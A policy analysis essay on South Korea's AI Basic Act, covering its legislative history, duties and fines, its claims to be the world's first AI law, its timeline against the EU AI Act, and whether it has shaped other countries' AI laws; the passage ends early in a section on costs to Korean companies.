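# Does South Korea gain or lose by regulating AI first?

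## What the AI Basic Act requires and in what sense it was first

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies that build or sell AI, and it took effect before most of the EU AI Act, the European Union's comparable law. People disagree about whether the country gains or loses by regulating this early. Backers, including the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which drafted the detailed rules and enforces the Act, argue that an early law lets a mid-sized country influence the rules others write and makes clear to its companies what they must do. Industry critics say it burdens startups, risks trade trouble with the United States and repeats mistakes South Korea made with earlier technology rules. Civic groups say it does too little for people whose jobs,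 loans or safety depend on an AI system's output.

### From bill to law

A government strategy of December 2019 put a general AI law on the agenda, and 23 lawmakers introduced one of the early bills on 1 July 2021. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes in detail what followed. Sangchul Park, who teaches law at Seoul National University, writes as both an insider and a critic. He advised the science ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped prepare proposals for amending the Act.

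Lawmakers proposed eleven bills in that first round, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved a merged text in February 2023. The science ministry wanted the law to declare a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed that clause, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024.

The next National Assembly started again with nineteen bills. Five came from the party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's briefing on the final vote. The Assembly's science committee merged the nineteen on 26 November 2024. During that round, lawmakers dropped the "allow first" clause and renamed the most closely regulated class of systems from "high-risk" to "high-impact" AI, a term they took from a Canadian bill that expired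 a few weeks later. On 17 December, the chair of the judiciary committee urged colleagues to pass the bill and fix any gaps later by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, it had overwhelming support from both parties, in the same month that President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and was impeached.

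Park thinks the hurry was deliberate, with the ministry putting speed ahead of a tidy text and committee members wanting to be early movers. Officials have partly conceded this. In the week the act took effect, deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Kim said the Assembly needed a foundation to keep the discussion going.

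The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, giving companies a year to prepare. In September 2025 it published a draft of the enforcement decree, a presidential decree that fills in thresholds, procedures and exceptions. It issued the final version on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

### The four groups of duties

The Act regulates one category of company, the "AI business operator", which covers both those that develop and provide AI and those that offer products or services built on somebody else's AI. The law firm Cooley warns that neither group matches the EU law's "provider" or "deployer", so a company cannot assume its EU classification applies in South Korea. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users there, but exempts systems that serve only national defence or security. It bans no use of AI outright, whereas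 the EU bans nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The notice and labelling duties in Article 31 affect the most companies. An operator that offers a product or service using generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. It must also label the output of generative AI as AI-generated. If sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing, the operator must disclose their origin in a way that users can clearly recognise, with some latitude for works of art. Park considers the two labelling clauses largely the same rule, repeated through a drafting error. Shin & Kim explain that the decree allows exceptions, for instance where the use of AI is already obvious or where a company uses it only internally.

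The heaviest set of duties concerns high-impact AI. A system falls into this class if it meets two conditions: it may significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights, and somebody uses it in a field that the Act lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, gives ten fields. Five of them mainly concern physical safety:

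- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- the operation of vehicles and transport systems

The other five mainly concern people's rights:

- systems for providing health care
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on an individual, such as hiring and loan decisions
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
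- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add further fields by decree.

An operator must check before launch whether its system belongs to the class, and may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If it does, Article 34 requires a risk management plan and a user protection plan. The operator must also be ready to explain, as far as the technology permits, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. A human must supervise the system, and the operator must keep records that prove these requirements have been met. Under the softer wording of Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess the system's effect on basic rights. The Act encourages these assessments by requiring state bodies to give priority to products that have gone through one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework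 Act* calls this use of public purchasing relatively novel.

Although the regime is broad on paper, the ministry has read it narrowly, mostly confining it to systems that decide without a human in the loop. According to Jie, officials said in January 2026 that no service then on the South Korean market qualified, though highly automated vehicles might eventually. The decree also exempts some products, such as self-driving cars and digital medical products, from all or part of the Article 34 measures if they comply with their own sector's laws.

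Article 32 applies to very large AI systems, measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds two further tests, of technical advancement and of risk. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties depend on the system's characteristics rather than its use, so Article 32 could cover a model that is never used in a hospital or to assess a loan application.

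Under Article 36, a foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea that passes certain revenue or user thresholds must name a person or firm in the country as its domestic representative and report the appointment to the ministry. This gives the ministry someone to hold accountable locally. The representative submits the safety results for large models, handles requests to confirm high-impact status and supports the company's other safety measures.

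### Promotion, and what a breach costs

The Act devotes six articles (31 to 36) to the duties and at least thirteen (13 to 25) to supporting the industry, according to the official English contents list filed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025). The government may give financial and administrative help for building AI data centres, and is to make the centres available to small firms as well as large ones. It is also to promote technical standards, fund projects that produce training data and run a system for supplying that data to the private sector. Other articles cover skilled workers, startups, regional clusters and expansion abroad. The Act also gives a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute and to the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, now the National AI Strategy Council.

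Park describes the law's combination of promotion and duties as logrolling, a trade of favours in which each camp gets something it wants. According to Park, ministry officials have said informally that promotion was the real purpose and that the duties were included to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, credits South Korea in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) with being the first country to put strategy, industrial policy and regulation into one statute. It also argues that the statute's "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten the strengths of its strategy and industrial policy.

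How blunt they are depends partly on the penalties, which are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, lists three breaches that can trigger it:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a domestic representative
- failing to obey an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation

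For other breaches, such as leaving a deepfake unlabelled, neglecting the risks of a very large model or skipping the Article 34 measures, the ministry can investigate and issue an order, and the operator risks a fine only if it defies that order. Press reports that fines follow only from ignored orders, including Jie's, are slightly wrong, because a missing notice or a missing representative is punishable directly. It is a little odd that a company risks an immediate fine for forgetting a notice on its chatbot but gets an order first for ignoring the dangers of a frontier model. The Article 35 impact assessment is not listed among the grounds for an order or a fine.

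For comparison, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Even the fixed sum is several hundred times the South Korean maximum. The South Korean fine can hardly deter a large company, but an order to suspend a service might. So might the cost of preparing the paperwork, which operators bear even if they never break a rule.

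### Three claims to be first

News reports have called the Act the world's first AI law in at least three senses, and the claims are not equally good.

The EU enacted a comprehensive AI law before South Korea did. It published its AI Act in July 2024, and the law entered into force on 1 August, almost five months before the vote in Seoul. Choi and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* both rank South Korea second in the world to enact such a law. South Korea was first in the Asia-Pacific region, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

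The claim to have the first general AI law fully in force is much stronger. Park calls the Act the first "horizontal" AI law to be fully implemented. A horizontal law applies one set of rules across all sectors. The Act was plainly ahead of the EU, whose rules on high-risk uses and labelling had not yet taken effect on 22 January 2026. Other laws in Park's notes make the claim slightly less clear. Peru passed a general AI law in July 2023, and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the South Korean Act. Italy's law took effect in October 2025 but operates within the EU framework. Japan's, also from 2025, relies on guidance without penalties. Vietnam's followed in March 2026. South Korea's claim holds up reasonably well, at least among standalone national laws with binding duties and sanctions, though Peru appears to have tied with it.

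Although the Act is in force, the ministry is largely refraining from investigations and fines for at least a year, so companies have legal duties but most penalties are on hold. The European Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026, during this grace period. South Korea therefore had the first general AI law in operation, but the EU had serious enforcement powers sooner.

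The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, more than five months before South Korea's duties for frontier AI. For models that pose "systemic risk", they include evaluating the model, reporting incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's earlier start weakens the claim by science ministry officials, reported by Jie, that the South Korean Act's safety duties for frontier AI were a world-first legislative step, though Kim added that this was "not about boasting". Both laws also rely on a technical threshold, although Jie's report suggests that only South Korea's does. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the South Korean figure, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

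California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also took effect before South Korea's law, by three weeks, on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Park traces Article 32 of the South Korean law partly to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. South Korean lawmakers thus enacted a version of the idea before California passed SB 53, its second attempt, in 2025.

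South Korea was the first single country to write safety duties for frontier models into national law, since the EU is a union and California is a state. That is much narrower than the headline claim. The Commission could not enforce its model rules until August 2026, but this does not rescue the broader claim, because the ministry is not generally enforcing Article 32 either. In January 2026 the ministry also believed that no model anywhere met the criteria, so by its own account the duty initially applied to no one.

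### The European calendar has moved

How far ahead South Korea is depends on the EU's timetable, which changed in the summer of 2026. The EU's duties for high-risk AI are the nearest European equivalent to South Korea's high-impact rules. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from a year later to AI inside regulated products. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* announced the regulation's final adoption. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Comparisons from early 2026 that assume the European high-risk rules would apply that August are out of date.

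The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that builds a high-risk system to an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Without the standards, it has to guess whether it does. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated to October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

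The calendar now runs as follows, with the South Korean and Californian dates for comparison.

| Date | What began or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU: bans on eight AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties for general-purpose models, including the most powerful |
| 1 January 2026 | California: SB 53 |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: most remaining rules, including notice and labelling; Commission can enforce the model duties |
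| 2 December 2026 | EU: ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus left the transparency rules mostly unchanged. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine and deepfakes to carry clear labels, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

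South Korea's lead over Europe therefore varies with the duty. For notice and labelling, it lasted a little over six months and has ended. South Korea never had a lead on rules for the most powerful models. For high-impact uses like hiring and lending, the lead would also have been six months, but Europe's postponement has stretched it to more than 22 months. For AI inside regulated products, it has grown from about 18 months to about two and a half years. Lawmakers passed the Act expecting the main European duties to follow within the year. Instead, South Korea will be a test case for rules on high-impact AI until the end of 2027, because its own are in force and Europe's are not.

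## How moving first could shape other countries' rules

Officials in Seoul see being a test case as an opportunity. Governments that want to regulate AI but have not decided how need an example to study, and South Korea has one of the few general AI laws in operation. If those governments borrow from it, companies in their countries will work under rules that South Korea helped shape.

### Seoul's argument and its premises

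In *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (2026), a Korea Herald article published ten days before the Act took effect, Jie gave roughly this reasoning. The United States will not pass a federal AI law soon because its parties cannot agree on one. The EU has a law but is revising it, and its main duties will not apply for some time. International norms on AI ethics and safety are therefore still unsettled, and a country that puts a working law into operation before the larger powers do can influence those norms far more than its size would suggest.

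Lim Mun-yeong, the standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Council, made a related argument against postponing the Act. "We can't delay indefinitely," Lim told Jie, because delay would only hurt the country's competitiveness in the global AI race. This claim is about industry rather than influence on other countries' rules. Having to comply earlier does not obviously make South Korean companies more competitive, but it might if foreign markets later adopt similar rules that those companies already know how to meet.

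Not everyone Jie interviewed thought the ambition was serious. One professor of international law, who spoke anonymously, called it "a policy race for headlines" and doubted that it would produce governance that lasts. The professor added that a country earns international credibility through coherence and inclusiveness as well as by going first. Markus Beham, who co-chairs the International Bar Association's human rights law committee, made a similar point in *Technology*, an article for the association (Mulrenan, 2026). He thinks AI needs a regulatory framework, but considers it counterproductive to pursue a pioneering role as an end in itself.

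The United States still has no general federal AI law. Park recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that President Trump signed an order in December telling the attorney general to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate on six priorities, including child protection and intellectual property. So the deadlock was real at the federal level, but other countries could still copy state laws. California's SB 53 was in force before the South Korean Act, and New York has begun to register companies under a safety law that starts in 2027.

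The premise about Brussels is also partly right. Europe has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026), published the day after the Act took effect, optimistically concluded that South Korea could become the global leader in AI safety regulation.

The premise about a working law is the weakest. South Korea's lead over Europe is longest on high-impact AI, but that is also where it has the least experience. In January 2026 the science ministry believed that no service on the market qualified as high-impact, and it had largely suspended investigations and fines. Foreign officials can read the Act, the decree and the guidelines, but they cannot yet learn much from South Korea about how a bank explains a refused loan under Article 34, or whether the human supervisor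 catches the system's mistakes. The notice and labelling duties apply to many more companies, so there is more to study, but Europe has had comparable rules in force since August.

### What Choi Hyung-du said in Las Vegas

Choi Hyung-du, one of the Act's main sponsors and vice chair of the National Assembly's science committee, put the case to a foreign audience on 6 January 2026 at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas. He spoke on a panel with Caitlín Higgins Ní Chinnéide, an Irish consul general, and Vic Fedeli, the economic development minister of the Canadian province of Ontario, according to CES's listing for the panel, *Innovation Without Borders*.

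Broadband Breakfast's *CES26* (2026), a news report on the panel, opens by saying that the EU and South Korean laws are beginning to "shape global standards". This is the reporter's wording and is not attributed to Choi. The report also gets two dates wrong. It places the panel in January 2025, a misprint for 2026, and says the Act was due to be enacted that week, although the Assembly had passed it more than a year earlier and it took effect over two weeks later.

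Choi's own remarks in the report were more modest. Choi said AI development depends on hardware (processors and memory chips), good data that can move between countries, and trust, which in Choi's account comes from shared standards rather than outright restrictions. South Korea's strategy was to encourage AI development while responding to public concern about high-risk applications.

A country that mainly wants its companies to sell abroad under a single set of rules could adopt rules written elsewhere. Choi's emphasis on hardware and data flows suggests an exporter's interest in having common rules more than a wish to write them. Choi's conference biography, CES's *Hyung Du Choi*, credits Choi with leading the passage of a law that made South Korea the second country in the world, not the first, with a comprehensive AI law.

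The other two panellists also wanted countries to cooperate. Higgins Ní Chinnéide said that AI inherently crosses borders and needs shared rules to grow, and Fedeli said that no jurisdiction could manage alone. But Fedeli named the EU as a partner for AI governance and the United Kingdom for digital infrastructure. In Broadband Breakfast's account, neither panellist mentioned borrowing anything from South Korea.

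### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

*The Brussels Effect*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), sets out the best-known theory of how one jurisdiction's rules spread to others. It argues that the EU could export its rules on privacy, competition, health and the environment without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguishes two versions of the effect. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide because that is cheaper than running several systems, and no foreign law has to change. In the de jure version, foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

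The de facto version depends on five conditions, and a jurisdiction needs all of them:

- a large and fairly homogeneous consumer market
- the institutions to make rules and enforce them
- the political will to make those rules strict
- targets that cannot leave, such as consumers, as opposed to capital
- products or conduct that companies cannot profitably vary by country

Bradford thought in 2021 that only the EU met all five conditions, but presented the theory as a general one that could apply elsewhere, so it is fair to test South Korea against it.

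South Korea's small market makes it harder for its rules to spread abroad. The country has about 52 million people against the EU's 450 million or so, and Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, calls it "a relatively small market" in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026). Its wealth helps somewhat, since Bradford links the demand for protective rules to income per head. But foreign companies also have a smaller share of the market than in most open economies. Park cites estimates that Naver, a domestic company, had 63% of the search market in 2025 and Google 30%, while Kakao, also domestic, accounted for 97% of mobile messaging. An American company that does a modest share of its business in South Korea has little reason to redesign a worldwide product around South Korean law.

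South Korea does better on regulatory capacity. The science ministry has long experience of regulating telecoms and internet companies, and it can draw on its own agencies and the AI Safety Institute. Expertise in the legislature is less even. By Park's count, eleven of the twenty members of the Assembly's science committee are former journalists, and only three have a background in science or technology. The committee also oversees broadcasting, which South Korean parties fight over bitterly, so they fill its seats with that in mind.

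A company that wants one product for all markets builds it to the strictest rules, which also satisfies the weaker ones, so "the more stringent regulator prevails", as Bradford puts it. The South Korean Act is deliberately weaker than the EU's. It bans no practices and, as Mulrenan points out, has no equivalent of the EU's compulsory conformity assessment, in which a company must prove that a high-risk product meets the rules before it can carry the CE mark. A company that has prepared for the European rules will already have done most of what South Korea requires, but the reverse is not true. The postponement in Europe gives South Korea the stricter rules on high-impact AI until December 2027, at least on paper. But companies planning worldwide products know that the European rules are coming, so they have little reason to build to a laxer standard in the meantime.

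South Korea most clearly meets the condition about targets. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market, so a company cannot escape it by moving an office. Mok gives an example of a South Korean rule that companies did avoid by moving. The country charges the sender of internet traffic for delivering it, and many foreign services moved their servers to neighbouring countries with no such charge. That charge fell on equipment, which can move, whereas the AI Basic Act applies to services that reach people in South Korea, who mostly stay where they are. A foreign company can still decline to serve them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early application of the theory to AI rules, treats the ability to leave the market as a separate part of this condition, and a company loses less by leaving a small market.

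Bradford considers the last condition, non-divisibility, the most important in the theory. It is met when separating products by country is technically hard, uneconomic or legally impossible, as with a global merger that has to satisfy every competition authority at once. Most of the Act's duties do not meet this condition. A chatbot provider can show a notice only to users in South Korea, and a company that sells hiring software can write a user protection plan for its South Korean customers alone.

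Some evidence suggests that companies make different versions of their products for different markets. Frederico Costa, head of AI policy for Asia and the Pacific at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told a conference in Seoul on 6 October 2026 that companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market as rules multiply. He said the largest cost rarely comes from any one country's regulation. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported the speech for ZDNet Korea in *같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야*. Costa was complaining about the cost of this rebuilding, and a company that found it high enough would switch to one worldwide version, probably built to European rules, since these are stricter and cover a bigger market.

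Safety duties for very large models are the most likely exception. A developer trains such a model once and sells it everywhere, so it makes sense to assess its risks only once. But European and Californian duties for these models came before South Korea's, which are set out in Article 32 and initially applied to no one. If developers have adopted a single worldwide safety programme, they would probably have done so without Article 32.

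South Korea therefore cannot expect companies to spread its rules abroad. Other governments could still copy those rules (the de jure version), which does not require South Korea to have a huge market. According to Bradford, governments copy EU rules partly because local companies that already comply with them lobby for the same rules at home. They also do so because the EU has political influence, offers technical help and writes precise, detailed laws in many languages, which countries with fewer specialists can easily adapt.

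South Korea's Act could serve as a model for other countries because it is far shorter than the EU's and available in English. But much of what companies must do appears only in the decree and the guidelines, so a government that copied only the Act would still have to write those requirements itself. Korean companies also seem unlikely to lobby for similar rules abroad. Park describes Naver and Kakao as ambivalent about the Act, welcoming its support for industry but worrying about its duties, so they probably won't press for the same duties in Vietnam or Indonesia.

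### Laws and bills in other countries

If the Act has influenced other countries, the signs should be in laws they drafted after December 2024, when the Assembly passed it. Several candidates were drafted earlier, which rules them out.

| Country | Law or bill | Dates | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | General AI law | Enacted July 2023; implementing decree September 2025, in effect 22 January 2026 | One set of rules across sectors |
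| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Introduced 2023; passed the Senate, then went to the lower house | One set of rules across sectors |
| Mexico | Several bills | One draft AI law dates from April 2024 | Still under discussion |
| Chile | AI systems bill | Admitted May 2024; passed the lower house, then went to the Senate | One set of rules across sectors |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Draft July 2024; passed 23 December 2025; in force 14 January 2026 | Principles, no penalties |
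| Japan | AI promotion law | 2025 | Guidance, no penalties |
| Colombia | Bill 422 | Submitted July 2025 | One set of rules across sectors |
| Kazakhstan | AI law | Signed 17 November 2025; in force 18 January 2026 | Three risk levels, banned uses |
| Vietnam | AI law | Draft September 2025; enacted 10 December 2025; in force 1 March 2026 | Risk-based rules |

Vietnam is the most promising case, because its officials knew about the South Korean law and had access to its text while writing their own. On 1 October 2025, with a Vietnamese draft open for public comment, the justice ministry's website carried a summary of the South Korean law (Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea*, 2025). The summary's English version describes the Act as already in effect, nearly four months too early, so somebody may have translated or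 revised it later. *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (Bảo Bình, 2025) quotes Ho Duc Thang, who directs an institute at the science and technology ministry, as saying in November that Vietnam would join the EU, South Korea and Japan among the first to enact a specialised AI law. He did not call any of them a model. An article in Vietnam Law Magazine likewise lists South Korea with the United States, China, the EU and Singapore.

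On its main choices, the Vietnamese draft seems to follow the EU rather than South Korea. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the draft included a set of prohibited acts, which the South Korean Act lacks, and special obligations for "high-risk" systems, the EU term that South Korea had dropped. It also phased in its duties, as the EU had done, with the high-risk obligations starting 18 months after the law itself. The title of a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, refers to the draft's "EU inspirations". Vietnamese drafters may have taken smaller points from South Korea, which a clause-by-clause comparison might reveal.

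Kazakhstan's law also looks more European than South Korean. EY (2025), an accounting and advisory firm, says the law sorts AI systems into minimum, medium and high risk, and that each system's owner decides its category. Mammadov (2026), in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*, reports that it bans AI that manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or reads their emotions without consent. The law took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's. This is stronger evidence against the claim that South Korea had the first general AI law in operation than Peru's law, which took effect the same day as South Korea's.

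Taiwan's AI law appears not to be a copy of South Korea's, though the two have almost the same name. Taiwan's government published a draft on 15 July 2024, five months before the vote in Seoul. The official history in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* describes consultations with industry and scholars and mentions no foreign model. According to MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act*, the law's principles largely match those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its drafters deliberately left out penalties.

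South Korea came up in Taiwan's debate mostly as a warning. In *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*, published in a Taiwanese technology newspaper in August 2025, Chiang and Chan wrote that the Act's definitions and its account of whom it regulates had caused numerous controversies. Industry observers they cited wanted Taiwan to avoid putting excessive obligations on businesses. South Korea's example was useful to Taiwan, but this was not the influence that supporters of Seoul's early move had intended.

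Taiwan may even compete with South Korea as a regional model. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, recommend its twenty-article law over the "stricter regimes" of the EU and South Korea. The law puts innovation first where the rules conflict, and requires the digital ministry to build a risk classification consistent with international standards. Mok and Chu suggest Japan as the first country that might follow. They overlook that Japan had already passed its own law in 2025, so their prediction of Taiwanese influence is no better supported than Seoul's prediction of South Korean influence. But Japan's choice is evidence against Seoul's prediction, because Japan legislated after South Korea, could study the South Korean Act, and chose guidance without penalties.

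Other governments also went their own way after the vote in Seoul. Park notes that Switzerland announced in February 2025 that it would keep legal changes as sector-specific as possible, and that India concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that it did not need a separate AI law for now. Of the Latin American entries in the table, only Colombia's bill is recent enough to have drawn on the finished Act. Park groups the region's laws with the EU's and South Korea's because they all regulate across sectors, but does not attribute any of them to South Korea's influence. More recently, Australia has been preparing compulsory risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (November 2026). Although the publication is South Korean, the article's subheading describes Australia as following the EU and American states.

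Other countries may still follow the Act. Most of these drafts were written before it or within months of it, and no one could have learned from its operation before January 2026. Brazil's and Chile's legislators could still amend their bills. Junho Lee, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told Mulrenan that the Act could become a "meaningful reference point" for the region if it operates effectively. That hope is reasonable but unproven, and the grace period delays the evidence that would justify it.

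The closest thing to direct evidence that foreign governments are paying attention comes from AWS. In the October speech, Costa said that South Korea was right to start with a year of guidance rather than enforcement, which gave companies and officials time to make the duties workable. Costa also said that AWS often points to South Korea as an important lesson when it talks to countries developing their own AI frameworks. Shim (2026) turned this into the headline *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, in which AWS calls the Act a reference case for global regulation.

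AWS has an obvious interest here because it sells cloud and AI services in South Korea. Three months earlier, one of its public policy executives had argued that the country's public bodies should be free to choose their own AI services, according to Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *AWS "공공기관도 AI 선택권 있어야"*. In October 2025, a lobby group that represents AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked the science ministry not to require outside certification. Costa praised the decision to hold back enforcement for a year without fines, and AWS might recommend the same decision to any government, whatever its AI law required. Costa named no country that had taken the advice, as Kim Dong-won reports the speech. For rules that work across borders, Costa recommended an international management standard, ISO 42001, and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST.

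Other countries may be more likely to copy the parts of the Act that promote the AI industry than the parts that regulate it. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, the Korean edition of ITIF's critical report on the Act, Kim and Omaar (2025) think the articles on data infrastructure, regional clusters, training and expansion abroad could become a model for other countries. Governments like to hand out support, and they don't have to enforce it against foreign companies. But if other countries copied only those articles, South Korea would not have shaped their rules on AI.

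### What South Korea took from others

So far, South Korea has taken more ideas about AI regulation from abroad than it has supplied. Its main source was the EU law, though the term "high-impact" came from Canada's lapsed bill and part of the frontier-model rules came from California's vetoed one. Park compares the South Korean and European duties in a table, and every South Korean duty has a European counterpart, from labelling deepfakes to appointing a domestic representative.

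Impact assessments may follow the same pattern. Article 35 of the Act resembles Article 27 of the EU law, which requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The EU's AI Office must supply a template for those assessments. If South Korean officials align their own guidance with that template, South Korea will have put its provision into force first but taken the practical details from the EU.

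Borrowing from the EU's AI law has practical benefits. Companies that sell in both markets face similar rules, and a mid-sized country saves effort by starting from a text that others have already debated. But borrowing also makes South Korea's claim to leadership harder to sustain, because a foreign government that likes the European approach can copy the EU's law directly. South Korea's distinctive contribution would have to be its lighter version, a single law that combines promotion of AI with a few duties and small fines. That version may well appeal to governments that find the EU's law too heavy, but they can also choose Japan's or Taiwan's, which are lighter still.

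Park finds the borrowing odd for a different reason. The EU wrote a single AI law for all sectors partly so that goods and services could move freely between its member states. South Korea is one country and had no such need, so it is unclear why it chose the European form or why it was in such a hurry.

### Park's explanation for the hurry

Park's answer starts with the history of the ministry and has little to do with influence abroad. Between 2008 and 2017 a series of reorganisations merged a science ministry with a telecoms ministry, and AI policy went to the telecoms side. The telecoms side, which Park compares to America's telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had expanded over the decades from the post to telephone networks, then to internet providers and digital platforms. AI was the next field. Several agencies wanted authority over a technology that touches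 every industry, and a law covering all sectors gave the ministry a claim to it. Park calls this "bureaucratic rent-seeking", meaning that officials sought more power for their own institution.

According to Park, the ministry also wanted the law passed quickly. Its subordinate agency, the National Information Society Agency, was assigned to draft the law, and lawmakers then introduced the bills. Park explains that South Korean ministries often use this route because a bill from the executive must first go through public notice and a regulatory impact assessment. In May 2024 a minister publicly warned that the opportunity would be lost if the bill did not pass that month, and in December a successor publicly urged the Assembly to pass it quickly for the good of the country.

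Park does not attribute all of this to self-interest. South Korean media and voters tend to blame the government after a serious accident if no punitive law was in place, so officials who expect that blame have good reason to legislate early.

The ministry wanted a law soon, while members of the Assembly's science committee wanted to be early movers and pass the first AI law. The office of one member, Lee Hae-min, later announced an Assembly award for the achievement. The lawyers' association Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two digital rights groups campaigned for a European-style law with outright bans. The National Human Rights Commission largely agreed with them, and in 2025 it also objected to a proposal to postpone the Act's regulatory provisions. The Assembly ended up passing an early law that followed the European form but left out the bans.

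Park took part in the dispute that the article recounts. Park advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU, and later chaired a Korean Association for AI and Law subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the National AI Strategy Council's instruction to amend the Act. Park also has a position in the council's global cooperation division, though the article presents its views as personal. Having lost the argument in 2021 and now helping to revise the law, Park has some reason to describe the original decision as a grab for power. Park's funding creates the opposite incentive, since the research grants come from the government, and the article thanks the science ministry for supporting criticism of its own policy.

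The account is strong where it rests on public records, such as the ministers' statements, the make-up of the committee and the civic groups' declarations. The judgement about rent-seeking is more speculative, because a ministry that sincerely believed the country needed a law soon could have behaved the same way. Officials rarely write down that they want more authority, and others can't easily check what they told Park informally.

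Even if Park is right about the officials' motives, the Act could still influence other countries and be a good example to them. Bradford says the EU's global influence was for a long time a largely unintended by-product of rules made for internal reasons. The haste matters more than the motives, because it left flaws in the text that other countries could copy. Two labelling clauses largely repeat each other. The Act also puts operators with different roles in a single category, and the ministry had to distinguish those roles afterwards in its guidelines. Park's advice to countries that want a lighter version of the European law includes avoiding that second flaw by keeping those who build AI legally distinct from those who use it.

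## Whether early rules give Korean companies certainty or cost them time

South Korean companies have to comply with the Act, and officials argue that this works in the companies' favour. Jie reported in January 2026 that officials expect clear standards at the outset to spare companies from later having services interrupted because they fall in a grey area, or being punished after the fact. Companies told Jie nearly the opposite. One industry source had asked the science ministry about high-impact AI and found the answers vague.

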